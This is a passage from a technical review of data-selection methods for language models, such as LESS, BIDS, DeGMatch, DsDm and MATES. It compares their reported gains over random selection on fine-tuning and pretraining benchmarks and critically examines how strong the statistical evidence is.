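where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up correctly. They adjust $\lambda$ until exactly $k$ examples have non-zero weight, and these are simply the $k$ examples with the highest similarity. The final training run ignores the weights, because using them did not improve results. What began as a theory of weighting and interaction ends up as a ranking by gradient similarity, which they apply to one query at a time in the manner of round-robin.

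Nikdan and colleagues save compute by calculating full gradients for only 4,096 "landmark" examples out of a pool of 200,000. For every example, they also calculate an embedding, a short vector derived from the model's first four layers, which takes little compute. They express each example's embedding as a combination of the landmarks' embeddings, and assume that the same combination of the landmarks' gradients approximates the example's gradient. They argue that an unbiased estimate with moderate error is enough to recover similar weights.

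By the paper's estimate, RDS+, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples, needs 2.9 to 3.5 times as much compute to select data as this method does. The estimate excludes the method's warm-up run on 10,000 random examples, the same number it later selects. For three of four models, the data it selected gave better average results across six tests than the data RDS+ selected.

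### Scoring with a smaller model

Gradients also take less compute to calculate with a smaller model. According to Xia and colleagues, data selected using one model should work for another when the inner products of the examples' gradients are roughly the same in both. They had some success with this, as data selected using Llama-2-7B also helped Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer.

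The limits appeared when they tried Pythia, a family of models in many sizes, on TyDiQA. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 14.9 with random training data, 17.7 with data selected by the 14-million-parameter version, and 32.6 with data selected by the 1-billion version, nearly as high as with the full pool. Xia and colleagues conclude that even the tiny model can select data effectively. That seems generous, since its selections beat random data by an average of about one point across the Pythia models, and they ran only one seed. Llama-2-7B scored 48.7 with data chosen by the 14-million model, four points lower than with random data, and neither of the larger Pythia selectors clearly beat random data.

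Nayak and colleagues report more encouraging results, with models of 135 million parameters selecting data for larger ones at a fraction of the compute. Other methods build a scorer that needs less compute instead of using an existing small model. Approx-LESS (2025) trains a regression model to predict influence scores, and Influence-Preserving Proxies (2026), or IPROX, builds a proxy for the scoring model. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* lists both as ways to reduce the compute LESS requires. Any such substitute adds a source of error, because its scores describe how examples affect the substitute rather than the target model. In the Llama result, the selected data were worse than no selection, and this became clear only when the target model was retrained.

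## Raising a target skill by choosing fine-tuning data

Most experiments on target skills test only the weakest of the four grades of success. They fine-tune one model on the highest-scoring examples and another on an equal number of random ones, then compare the two. A few go further and check whether more accurate scores select better data, or whether the model's accuracy falls steadily as the training examples become less similar to the queries.

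Xia and colleagues ran the basic comparison for LESS on three models and three tests. The pool contained no obvious examples of the target tests, so LESS had to select useful data from other kinds of task. The results for the 5% selections are averages over three random seeds.

| Model and test | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Gain | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 3.7 | 51.6 |
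| Llama-2-7B, TyDiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 53.4 | 54.0 | 0.6 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, TyDiQA | 53.0 | 54.6 | 1.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, BBH | 47.0 | 50.6 | 3.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 1.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral-7B, TyDiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 3.4 | 57.7 |
| Mistral-7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 1.5 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. Such consistent gains would be very unlikely if its ranking carried no information. Xia and colleagues write that LESS gained 2 to 5 points for every model and test, but four of the nine gains are below 2 points and none is above 3.7. They did record a gain of 4.8 points for Mistral-7B on TyDiQA, but with data selected using Llama-2-7B. Some individual gains are also uncertain. For Mistral-7B on TyDiQA, the LESS results had a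 standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds.

In five of the nine cases, the LESS selection also beat the full pool, which is twenty times as large. Xia and colleagues suggest that the full pool contains examples that are irrelevant or harmful for a given test. That may be right, but the scores don't account for all of the improvement. For Mistral-7B on BBH, a random 5% beat the full pool by 1.5 points, half of LESS's margin.

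With Llama-2-7B, LESS beat the strongest low-compute selector, the keyword search BM25, by 1.7 to 3.5 points. RDS, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples, did worse than random selection on all three tests. For one Bengali question with a passage containing the answer, BM25 and RDS chose Bengali examples of other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS chose an English example in which the model also had to answer from a given text. This suggests that the gradients depend on the task as well as the language or topic.

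### More accurate scores

If LESS works by estimating influence, more accurate estimates should select better data. Xia and colleagues varied how they computed the scores for Llama-2-7B, then averaged accuracy over the three tests.

| How the 5% was selected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0 |
| LESS without a warm-up run | 46.2 |
| Warm-up on 5% of the pool, one checkpoint | 47.8 |
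| Warm-up on 5%, four checkpoints (standard LESS) | 49.3 |
| Warm-up on 25%, four checkpoints | 49.9 |
| Warm-up on 100%, four checkpoints | 50.5 |

The theory predicts this order. Compressing the gradients less also improved the results. Together, these results are better evidence for the scores than the gains over random data are, because there is no reason to expect a longer warm-up to improve a ranking based on topic alone.

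These results have weaknesses, however. Without a warm-up run there are no Adam averages, so Xia and colleagues had to use plain gradients for that row, which therefore differs from the others in both warm-up and gradient type. The steps from 5% to 25% and from 25% to 100% are 0.6 points each, about the standard deviation across seeds on a single test. A longer warm-up also changes what the scores estimate. After a warm-up on the full pool, they describe a model trained on all the data, whereas the final model will see only a twentieth of it. That version is also impractical, because the developer must first fine-tune a model on the whole pool, and a model trained that way already averages 49.6 in the results above.

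Xia and colleagues chose fine-tuning data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B using either the model's own gradients or those of Llama-2-7B, and compared the results on all three tests. The data chosen using Llama-2-7B did better in three of the six cases, the data chosen using the model's own gradients did better in two, and one was a tie. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because if a score estimates what an example does to a particular model, using that model's own gradients should work best.

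Nayak and colleagues found something similar with more selectors. Llama-2-7B did better on three of five target tasks with data selected by the smaller Llama 3.2 3B than with data it had selected itself. At larger budgets, selectors with around 135 million parameters also beat Llama-2-7B's own selections on three tasks. But Pythia-160M, a slightly larger selector, did no better than random selection on several tasks. Overall, much of the useful information in the scores seems to concern the examples and the target task, and to be common to many models. This helps developers who want to select data with less compute, but it weakens the claim that the scores measure effects on one particular model.

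### Ten bands of distance

Nayak and colleagues tested examples from across the whole ranking, rather than only the top 5%. They used round-robin selection to order the roughly 198,000 examples in the Tulu V2 pool from most to least similar to the queries, and cut the list into ten equal bands. For each band, they trained Llama-2-7B on the top 500 examples. If the scores are right, loss on the query set should rise and test accuracy should fall with each successive band.

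They did this for five target tasks and three ways of representing an example. The first used the LESS gradient features. The second was RDS+, which Ivison and colleagues developed in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025). It averages the model's internal states over an example, giving later tokens more weight. The third, EMBED, used a separate sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into vectors. With ten bands for each combination, the experiment needed 150 training sets.

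With LESS, the query loss rose steadily with distance on every task, and the nearest band always had the lowest loss. Nayak and colleagues measured how closely loss followed distance with Spearman's correlation, which compares two orderings and equals 1 when they agree completely. The correlation was high for LESS but low or inconsistent for the other two representations. The farthest band had the lowest loss with RDS+ on BBH and with EMBED on MMLU-Pro.

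This is good evidence for the third grade of success, in which a larger score goes with a larger effect. It is also a fair test of LESS, which is meant to estimate the effect on query loss. But the loss was measured on the same query examples used to rank the pool, only 8 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at most 81 for any task. An ordering also can't show whether the farthest examples harm the skill or only help it less, or how large their effect is.

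Accuracy on the separate test questions followed distance less reliably. For LESS, the correlation was strong on four of the five tasks, so lower query loss usually went with higher accuracy within that ranking. Between rankings it often didn't. On four of the five tasks, the model trained on EMBED's nearest band was more accurate than the model trained on LESS's nearest band, although its query loss was much higher.

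The length of the examples may be part of the reason. LESS selected shorter examples than RDS+ or EMBED, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped those two methods at larger budgets. If so, some of the difference comes from how much text the model trained on, and it would be fairer to compare the methods using equal numbers of tokens rather than equal numbers of examples.

Nayak and colleagues also divided the nearest band, about 20,000 examples, into ten smaller ones. Query loss still correlated with LESS distance, but the models differed little in accuracy. A developer choosing 500 examples from the nearest tenth of the pool therefore gains little from ranking that tenth precisely.

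They support the use of distance with a bound on the loss of a model trained on a selected set $S$, given a query set $Q$ and a test set $T$:

$$L_T(\theta_S) \le W_1(S,Q) + W_1(Q,T) + L_S(\theta_S) + \text{sampling error} + \tilde\lambda.$$

Here $W_1$ is the optimal transport distance between two sets, and $L_S(\theta_S)$ is the error left on the selected data after training. The last term, $\tilde\lambda$, is small only if some selection from the pool can produce a model that does well on the selected, query and test data together. Choosing data closer to the queries reduces the first term, but this may fail because the other terms can be large if the queries are unlike the test data, the selected examples are noisy or contradictory, or the pool lacks the skill.

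The bound is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for explaining the results. It assumes a loss of the form $|y - f(x)|^q$, which language models are not trained with. To hold with probability $1-2\delta$, it also requires a query set whose size grows as $\delta^{-(d'+2)}$, where $d'$ is larger than the number of feature dimensions. Even if the features varied in only ten dimensions, this factor would exceed a trillion at $\delta = 0.1$.

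### Larger budgets, newer models and another pool

The ten bands are parts of one ranking. To compare selected data with random data, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples, with three runs per setting. LESS with round-robin gave the lowest query loss for every task and budget, while RDS+ and EMBED sometimes gave a higher loss than random data.

On test accuracy, LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, and RDS+ did best on GSM8K. On Codex, a programming task, random selection was competitive at larger budgets. At small budgets it usually lost to the targeted methods, but as the budget grew it often matched or beat several of them. The gap inevitably narrows somewhat, because the targeted methods pick the most relevant examples first and a larger selection has to include less relevant ones. The narrowing still matters in practice because random selection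 takes almost no compute.

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. LESS distance still correlated with query loss on all four. Its correlation with accuracy was weaker on tasks such as BBH and Codex for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which were trained on very large amounts of text for their size. With round-robin selection, LESS remained the best of the three representations on most tasks.

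Nayak and colleagues also tested the original model without fine-tuning, a control that many selection papers omit. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored higher without fine-tuning than with any of the selected sets, so a gain over random selection would only mean that the selected data lowered the score less. They suggest that Qwen3 had nothing left to learn about the task from the pool, or that test questions had leaked into its pretraining data.

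The pool mattered at least as much as the model. Dolci Instruct is a newer collection that adds synthetic and curated examples of mathematics, code and other skills. On a random sample of 200,000 of its examples, LESS distance again tracked query loss. RDS+ and EMBED often matched or beat LESS in accuracy on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, but LESS still had the highest accuracy on TyDiQA with every model. Random selection was again competitive at larger budgets.

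The paper is less clear about how well distance predicted accuracy on this pool. Its main text calls the relationship less consistent than the one between distance and loss, while its appendix describes the correlation as often strong, and stronger for LESS than for the other representations. LESS was linked to query loss across pools and models, but its advantage in accuracy was not consistent across them.

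### A benchmark with one set of rules

Comparing results between papers is difficult because a new scoring method often comes with a new way of turning scores into a dataset, such as a step that makes the selection more diverse, and a gain could come from either. Jiao and colleagues built the DATE-LM benchmark to separate the two. Each method scores the same training examples against the same reference examples, and the benchmark then applies the same selection rule and evaluation to all the scores. DATE-LM covers data selection, the filtering of toxic and biased data, and tracing facts to their sources. It also provides trained models and scripts so researchers can test a new method without repeating all the training.

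For fine-tuning, Jiao and colleagues took their pool of examples from Tulu 3, a successor to Tulu V2. They selected the top-ranked examples for one target test at a time and trained Llama 3 8B on them with LoRA. They repeated the random selection three times, which gives some idea of how much accuracy varies by chance.

| Selection | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, range of three draws | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 | 1× |
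| Random, average | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

LESS did not beat the random average on any of the three tests, and on BBH it did worse than all three random draws. Gradient similarity fell below the random average on all three tests, so neither gradient method reached the lowest grade of success. RDS+ was the only method that beat all three random draws on two tests. Jiao and colleagues note that this agrees with Ivison and colleagues, who also found that comparing representations can work better than comparing gradients, with less compute.

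It is hard to say why LESS gained 2.6 to 3.7 points with Llama-2-7B and nothing here, because the model, the pool and some details of selection all changed. One likely reason is that newer models have less to learn from this kind of data. Nayak and colleagues left MMLU out of their main experiments because they considered it largely saturated. The selection rule may matter too, since plain top-ranked selection did worse than round-robin in several of their comparisons. Each attribution method has only one result per test, so small differences between methods mean little.

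A gradient method can look necessary because it was compared with a poor version of a simpler method. The RDS that lost to random selection in the experiments of Xia and colleagues used only the final token's representation. RDS+, which averages representations over the whole example, beat the gradient method LESS on MMLU and BBH in DATE-LM.

### Scores on different scales

A developer often wants a model with several skills. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, evaluated LESS on seven benchmarks at once, covering code, mathematics, logic, general knowledge and following instructions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data selected from UltraInteract, a dataset built to teach reasoning. With 5% of the data selected, LESS averaged half a point more than random selection, but at 10% and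 15% it averaged half a point less. It was consistently better on IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions, and 2 to 3 points worse on BBH.

Part of the cause was that LESS ranks scores for different tasks together. Dai and colleagues found that average scores differed greatly between tasks and were especially high for MMLU, so examples whose highest score was for MMLU took up much of the budget. Yet LESS did slightly worse on MMLU than random selection at the two larger budgets.

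Dai and colleagues considered the length of the query answers as an explanation. In six of the seven tasks, shorter answers went with higher average scores, and MMLU's answers are the shortest. LESS already divides out gradient magnitude, so this bias probably comes from the direction of the averaged gradients. But answer length is at best part of the explanation, because IFEval did not fit the pattern and the correlation between score and length across individual queries was close to zero, at −0.08.

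Their method, BIDS, makes two changes. It first puts all queries on the same scale. For each query $j$, it subtracts the mean score $\mu_j$ over the pool and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$A^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

BIDS then selects examples one at a time, comparing each candidate's scores with the average scores of those already selected. Suppose the selected set averages 1.5 for query A and 0.2 for query B. A candidate that scores 2.0 for A exceeds the average by 0.5, while one that scores 1.0 for B exceeds it by 0.8. BIDS takes the second candidate, although its score is lower.

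| Average over seven tests, Llama-3-8B | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| LESS | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

With Mistral-7B, BIDS beat random selection by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Removing the one-at-a-time selection lowered the average for Llama-3-8B by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and also removing the rescaling lowered it by a further 0.1 to 0.7. These small but consistent differences suggest that the original scores contained useful information that LESS's selection rule did not use.

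Dai and colleagues also report that four epochs of training on a 15% subset selected by BIDS gave a slightly higher average score than four epochs on the full pool, 47.1 against 46.7. The differences on individual tests were larger. BIDS was better by more than 5 points on both BBH and IFEval, but the full pool was better by more than 4 points on each of the two mathematics tests, so keeping all the data is the better choice for developers who mainly want mathematical skill.

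The analysis of the selected sets has a more important result for attribution. Ranking by the highest scores produced sets with higher average influence on almost every task than BIDS did, but BIDS produced better models. If effects simply added up, the set with the highest average influence on a task should help that task most. Overlap between the selected examples is the likely reason it didn't. This is evidence against the third grade of success, since a larger total score did not produce a larger improvement, but it is imperfect because the scores concern loss and the tests measure accuracy.

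### Pruning a small reasoning dataset

Data selection for reasoning chooses among examples with long worked solutions, from which a model learns to reason step by step before it answers. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, removed examples from LIMO, a small set of mathematics problems that its developers had already curated. Most of their experiments removed 10% or 20% of the data, a much smaller change than keeping only 5%.

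They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all of LIMO and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH500 before and after. Fine-tuning corrected some wrong answers and made some right answers wrong. They used these two groups as separate query sets and computed influence functions with EK-FAC on the loss of the fine-tuned model's answers. This ties the scores to changes that fine-tuning caused, which is an improvement on using queries that only represent the subject.

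Humane and colleagues used three rules to remove fine-tuning examples. The first removed the 20% that contributed least to the new right answers, and the second removed the 10% that contributed most to the new wrong answers. The third combined these criteria, removing 10% of examples that contributed little to the right answers and a lot to the wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the model again on what remained.

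| Removed from LIMO | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Random 10% | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 10% by RDS+ | 80.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 20% that helped right answers least | 79.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 10% that caused most wrong answers | 78.8 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| 10% by the combined rule | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |

The combined rule did best or tied for best on all three tests, and Humane and colleagues conclude that influence-based pruning works within a model family. The evidence is weak because they trained only once for each setting. AMC23 has 40 problems, and the model answered each eight times, so the combined rule's lead over random removal on that test is two correct answers in 320. Removing a random 10% of the data also improved all three results. There is no obvious reason for random removal to help this much, which suggests that results vary by at least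 a point or two from run to run.

Removing the 20% of examples scored as least helpful did worse than random removal on two of the three tests, although the random control removed only half as much data. No run removed the examples scored as most helpful, so it remains unknown whether accuracy would fall without them, as the scores predict.

Humane and colleagues also used the pruned sets to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was not used in the scoring. No method consistently beat the others, and random removal did best on AIME24, a set of competition problems. The value of an example may depend on the model, or there may have been no real benefit to transfer, since the gains on the original model were so uncertain.

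### Long solutions and their shared gradients

In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a much larger pool of 93,000 mathematical solutions, averaging about 6,000 tokens each. They selected 10,000 for each target test, using 50 reference problems with verified solutions as the query set, and fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

They found that gradient methods distinguished poorly between targets. Among the candidate training examples for a mathematics test, the 50 directions along which the gradients varied most accounted for 87% to 89% of the total variance. Mostly the same directions dominated whichever test they were selecting for, so different query sets produced very similar rankings.

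A large component shared by most gradients can hide the differences between candidates. Suppose the target's gradient is $(10, 1)$ and two candidates have gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their cosines with the target are 1 and 0.98, so they look almost equally good. If the first component is common to nearly all the data, removing it leaves $1$ for the target and the first candidate, and $-1$ for the second candidate, which now points in the opposite direction.

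DeGMatch does this in three steps. It first uses text embeddings to narrow the pool to the 30,000 problems most similar to the reference problems. It then computes gradients for the starting model, subtracts the average gradient of these candidates and removes the leading directions of variation. Finally, it multiplies two quantities:

$$s_i = d_i\, m_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the average cosine between candidate $i$'s gradient and the nearest target gradients, and $m_i$ is the length of the candidate's gradient after projection onto the span of the target gradients. The method therefore keeps some of the information about gradient size that LESS drops, and it needs no warm-up run.

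| Training data | Tokens per epoch | Average over eight mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10,000 | 60 million | 55.0 |
| LESS | 71 million | 57.0 |
| GIST | 86 million | 58.0 |
| RDS+ | 85 million | 58.2 |
| The longest solutions | 142 million | 58.7 |
| DeGMatch | 87 million | 60.7 |
| Full pool of 93,000 | 561 million | 58.8 |

Every gradient method in the table beat random selection. But LESS, GIST and RDS+ all did worse than choosing the longest solutions, which uses no information about the target. Choosing the longest solutions means training on more than twice as many tokens as random selection, so part of its advantage may come from extra training. DeGMatch did better than choosing the longest solutions, with far fewer tokens.

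Lee and colleagues also selected data for smaller models. With Qwen2.5-3B, DeGMatch averaged 16.1 on four competition tests, against 14.6 for random selection. With Qwen3-1.7B, it averaged 14.9 against 14.2, though RDS+ was slightly ahead. DeGMatch used fewer tokens than random selection with both models, so solution length is unlikely to explain the gains, although the differences are small.

An experiment with 3,000 examples tested how much each part of the method contributed. Random selection averaged 41.4 on the four tests. Choosing by text similarity alone raised the average to 43.6, and ranking by the original gradient directions raised it to 44.9. Removing the shared directions raised it to 45.9, and including the size term raised it to 46.5. Removing the shared directions therefore added about 1 point, less than half of the gain from text similarity over random selection. Three of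 the four tests are AIME papers with about 30 problems each, so the smaller gains are uncertain.

DeGMatch also worked outside mathematics. With 5,000 science examples or 3,000 programming examples, it beat random selection by 2 to 6 points on four tests. On one programming test it only tied with another method. Lee and colleagues did not include LESS in these comparisons, so the results can't show whether removing shared directions helps gradient methods in these subjects.

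However, if most candidates push the model in a direction that also lowers the loss on the target, that shared push is a real part of their influence. DeGMatch removes it, which makes the ranking more specific to the target, but the resulting score no longer estimates the total change in loss from training on an example. In the two-number example, a small training step on either candidate would lower the target loss by nearly the same amount, but the corrected scores have opposite signs.

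## Choosing pretraining data by predicted effect

Pretraining is a harder test of influence scores than fine-tuning. The pool is far larger, often hundreds of millions of passages, so any one example has a tiny effect. A developer can repeat fine-tuning, but retraining to measure that effect in pretraining is rarely practical, because even a model with a billion parameters can take days to train. Pretraining also starts from random parameters, not from a model that can already write and answer questions. The model changes more over the run, so an example that helps early may not help later. The goal is usually broad ability, which a query set can represent only through a few chosen tasks.

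Researchers have saved compute by training small models, cutting the training run short, or measuring one component of the model instead of its accuracy.

### Predicting loss from the contents of the training set

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, treated selection as an optimization problem: among all subsets of a given size, find the one whose trained model has the lowest loss on a target task. Nobody can train a model on every subset, so they predict the loss with a linear model called a datamodel. Each example $i$ in the pool has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the prediction for a training set $S$ is the sum

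$$\hat L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

According to this prediction, the best set of $k$ examples is the $k$ with the lowest weights. Each weight is in effect an influence score for the target loss, so an example with a negative weight should lower that loss. The sum is another form of the additive forecast.

One way to fit such weights is to train many models on random subsets and regress their losses on which examples each subset contained, but this takes too many runs for a large pool. Engstrom and colleagues instead used TRAK, an estimator that treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters and calculates the weights from gradients. Most of the compute went to calculating a gradient for every example with four 125-million-parameter models.

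The researchers chose data from C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, which they cut into 217 million examples of 1,024 tokens. In the first experiment, they chose data for one target task at a time, then trained a 125-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens. The four tasks were SQuAD (reading comprehension), Jeopardy (trivia), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and a set of simple algorithmic problems. They tested the models on separate questions, and trained ten models on randomly chosen data to see how much results vary.

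DsDm beat random selection on all four tasks, and its models matched or beat a larger model trained on random data with ten times the compute. Two other methods in the comparison choose text that resembles the target. One trains a classifier to tell target text from web text, as GPT-3's developers did to pick documents like those in high-quality sources. The other, DSIR, chooses text to match the target's frequencies of short word sequences. Both did about as well as DsDm on LAMBADA, but did not consistently beat random selection on SQuAD and the algorithmic problems.

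Text chosen for its similarity to the target task looked better to a human reader than the text DsDm chose. For SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, the two similarity methods chose encyclopedic prose, while DsDm's choices included a sofa advertisement containing a question and a dictionary entry followed by nonsense sentences. The examples DsDm rated worst for SQuAD often contained questions and answers too, but a model trained on them did worse than one trained on random data. Engstrom and colleagues compare these examples to mislabeled data. Ranking them last is not an obvious result of a similarity search, so this is good evidence that DsDm's scores predict both which data helps and which data hurts.

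Performance also fell as the selection grew to take in lower-ranked examples, as it would with any informative ranking.

In the second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues chose data for SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together and tested the models on 15 other benchmarks. They used the scores from the 125-million-parameter models to select data for models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Each average below is calculated from their results on three benchmarks. The last column shows a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with twice the compute.

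| Benchmarks | DsDm | Random | Classifier | DSIR | Random, 2× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 54.4 | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 60.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 33.0 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 34.3 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| All 15 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 |

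On average, DsDm matched the model trained with twice the compute, so the paper claims a twofold saving. Nearly all of the gain came from reading comprehension and world knowledge, the skills closest to the SQuAD and Jeopardy targets. This is encouraging for attribution, because the improvement appeared where we would expect from the chosen targets. On commonsense reasoning and language understanding, DsDm did slightly worse than random selection, so the compute a developer saves depends on what the tests measure.

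The classifier and DSIR did worse than random selection on average, but in this comparison they selected text similar to Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, while DsDm targeted three specific tasks. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tested all the methods with those three tasks as the target. The classifier and DSIR still did no better than random selection, so the choice of target doesn't explain DsDm's advantage.

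### Scores from brief training steps

DsDm computes its scores once, before the main run. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, argue that the scores should follow the model as it learns. They measure influence directly on the model in training. They take its current parameters $\theta$, train for one step on a single example $x$ to get $\theta_x$, and record how far the loss on a set of reference data falls:

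$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta_x).$$

LESS estimates the effect of a single training step from the product of two gradients, whereas MATES takes the step and measures the result. Each measurement took about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion parameters, which is far too slow for a whole web crawl. Yu and colleagues therefore measured 160,000 examples during the run and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the results from the text alone. BERT then scored the rest of the pool.

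The first 10,000 steps of training use random data. MATES then measures new scores, updates BERT, selects a fifth of the pool for the next 10,000 steps, and repeats the process. It selects by Gumbel-top-$k$ sampling, which adds random noise to the scores and takes the highest, so high-scoring examples are likely but not certain to be selected. A temperature setting controls how much the noise matters.

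Yu and colleagues trained models with 410 million and one billion parameters on 25 billion tokens of C4. They used LAMBADA as the reference data and averaged accuracy over nine other tasks. They report the total compute for selection and training relative to random selection.

| Selection | 410M accuracy | 410M compute | 1B accuracy | 1B compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 1× | 46.4 | 1× |
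| DSIR | 44.3 | 1× | 46.3 | 1× |
| LESS | 44.6 | 39× | – | – |
| DsDm | 44.9 | 1.7× | 46.7 | 1.2× |
| QuRating | 45.2 | 4.1× | 46.9 | 2.1× |
| SemDeDup | 45.2 | 1.2× | 47.1 | 1.1× |
| MATES | 45.8 | 1.3× | 47.5 | 1.1× |

MATES had the highest average at both sizes and beat random selection in 17 of 18 comparisons on individual tasks, but the margins are small. The standard errors Yu and colleagues give for each task imply a standard error of about 0.45 points for the nine-task average, if the errors are independent. Two models must then differ by about 1.2 points to pass the usual 95% threshold, and MATES beat random selection by 1.3 and 1.1 points. The real threshold is lower because the models all answer the same questions, but the standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which would raise it.

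Yu and colleagues also say that MATES roughly doubles the gain of what they consider the best earlier method, QuRating, which ranks documents by educational value learned from GPT-3.5's judgments. At one billion parameters, though, SemDeDup, which only removes documents with nearly the same meaning, did better than QuRating. MATES leads SemDeDup by 0.4 points. The paper makes a more striking claim about compute, that the billion-parameter model reached the accuracy of random selection with 43% of the total compute. Accuracy rises slowly late in a run, so a gain of about one point can correspond to a lot of training.

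DsDm gained only 0.3 to 0.4 points here, compared with 2 points in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues. The tests differ, and so does the target, which here was LAMBADA alone. Engstrom and colleagues had already found that a model trained on data selected for LAMBADA alone was worse at world knowledge than one trained on randomly selected data.

The evidence is better for MATES's main idea, that the scores need updating. When BERT learned from scores measured at a single checkpoint, its predictions correlated below 0.5 with scores from other points in the run. With regular updates, the correlation rose to about 0.7 by step 40,000. Models trained on data chosen with the fixed scores were also less accurate, especially early in the run. One Wikipedia passage about a football game fell from near the top of 80,000 documents at step 20,000 to below 22,000th at step 30,000. Some of that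 drop may be noise, but a list of the best pretraining documents seems to go out of date quickly.

MATES, like DsDm, adds up the scores of individual examples. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation because pretraining depends on the combined effect of many batches. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) addresses this with an extension, Group-MATES, which measures the effect of training on groups of examples and trains a model to predict how examples interact. To keep the search manageable, it clusters the pool by influence before selecting. On DCLM, a benchmark for pretraining data, Group-MATES achieved a core score 10% higher than the benchmark's own baseline dataset and 5% higher than methods that score examples individually. Both percentages are relative, so the gains in points are smaller. The second comparison is more useful for attribution because it suggests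 that interactions between examples matter enough to change which data are best.

### Two hundred steps from a checkpoint

The pretraining task in DATE-LM avoids a full training run. Jiao and colleagues start from a billion-parameter model that has already trained for either 10,000 or 30,000 steps. Each method scores examples from FineWeb, another large web crawl, with LAMBADA as the query set. The model then trains for 200 steps on 100,000 selected examples while the learning rate falls toward zero. Lowering the learning rate usually comes at the end of pretraining and improves the model quickly, so differences between datasets show up sooner. The evaluation averages accuracy over seven tasks.

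| Selection | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.7 | 49.8 | 1× |
| BM25 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 1× |
| Similarity of representations | 47.5 | 50.2 | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | 47.6 | 50.3 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.8 | 50.1 | 1.13× |
| EDU | 47.7 | 50.6 | 1.07× |

Every method beat random selection, but the influence methods did no better than the rest. EDU, a classifier that rates how educational a document is and uses neither the model nor the query set, performed best at the later checkpoint and nearly matched MATES at the earlier one. BM25, the keyword search, matched gradient similarity with a fraction of the compute.

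Even the evidence for gains over random selection is weaker than it looks. At the earlier checkpoint, more than half of MATES's one-point gain came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions on which the model trained on randomly selected data did unusually badly. The results also use each method's best sampling temperature. Jiao and colleagues tried up to four and found that a poor choice could make a method perform worse than random selection. Taking the best of several runs favors the scored methods, since random selection has no temperature to tune.

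A run of 200 steps can show whether the selected data help a model at that point in its training. In one respect this is an easier test for gradient similarity and MATES than a whole pretraining run, because they estimate the effect of a single step and 200 steps are much closer to that. But so short a run can't show whether the gain lasts, whether similar examples stop helping after thousands of steps, or whether updating the scores is worth the compute. Jiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from short runs carried over to full training, and they expect methods that adapt to the model to do better in longer runs. The experiments with MATES are consistent with that expectation, though they used a different data pool.

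### Making a component form earlier or later

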